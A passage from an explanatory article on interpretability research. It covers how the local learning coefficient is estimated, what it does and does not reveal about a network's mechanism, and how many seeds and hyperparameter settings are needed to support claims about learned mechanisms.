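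In practice, researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling weights near the trained network. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) uses the formula

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the sampled weights − loss of the trained network),

where n is the number of examples and β controls how far the samples may stray. For L = w⁴ and L = w⁶, this gives ¼ and ⅙, as it should. In a large network, the estimate depends on how well the samples cover the neighbourhood.

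*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studies a network that compresses six features into two hidden dimensions. The network can represent five of them as the corners of a pentagon, with a loss of 0.069 and a coefficient of 7, or all six as a hexagon, with a loss of 0.048 and a coefficient of 8.5. The hexagon's coefficient is higher because it fixes three more weights, each of which adds ½. But a variant of the pentagon also has a coefficient of 8.5, so we can't infer from equal coefficients that two solutions work in the same way. We can infer from different coefficients only that the loss surface has a different shape around each solution.

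There is some evidence that training settings affect the local learning coefficient. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), the 2023 paper found that estimates of the coefficient can capture differences in complexity associated with training heuristics. The theory's implications for ordinary training are less clear. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) notes that the theory is best understood for Bayesian learning, which averages over many sets of weights, weighted by how well they fit the data. SGD instead ends at one set of weights, which depends on where it started and how long it ran.

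Experiments have shown that the learning rate can change which features small networks use and how sparsely they represent them. The idea that the width or sharpness of a low-loss region reveals a network's mechanism is an inference, and the existing evidence mostly counts against it.

### Which runs a claim needs

Researchers can describe a single checkpoint without training other networks, but to support any broader claim they need to repeat the training, first with new seeds.

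The MNLI experiment gives an idea of how many runs are needed. Its rarer mechanism appeared in 12 of 100 runs. If that is the true frequency, five runs would all miss it 53 per cent of the time, and a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once requires 24 runs. Comparing one run at each of two learning rates would be misleading, because two runs with identical settings would learn different mechanisms 21 per cent of the time.

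| Claim about a mechanism | Runs to compare |
|---|---|
| The training recipe usually produces it | Many seeds with the same settings |
| It does not depend on the learning rate | Several rates, at least a factor of ten apart, with many seeds at each |
| Noise matters more than step length | Learning rate and batch size changed together, then each changed alone |
| It does not depend on weight decay | Several decay strengths, including none, with checkpoints from late in training |
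| It holds for other architectures | Different widths and depths, with the same optimiser settings |

Researchers should compare networks at equal training loss as well as at equal numbers of steps, because a slower run may not yet have reached a mechanism that forms later in training. Under AdamW, changing the learning rate also changes how fast the weights shrink, so one set of runs should keep the product of learning rate and weight decay constant. Researchers should also test every network on inputs for which the possible cues predict different answers, then repeat the interpretability analysis used on the original network.

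Nobody can afford to pretrain a large language model dozens of times. Researchers can repeat the comparison in smaller models with the same recipe, although a mechanism may change with size. They can also continue training from a saved checkpoint with different settings, which is much cheaper but tests only the influence of settings after that point. If the network had already settled into a basin by then, they could find the same mechanism every time even if a different early learning rate would have led to another.
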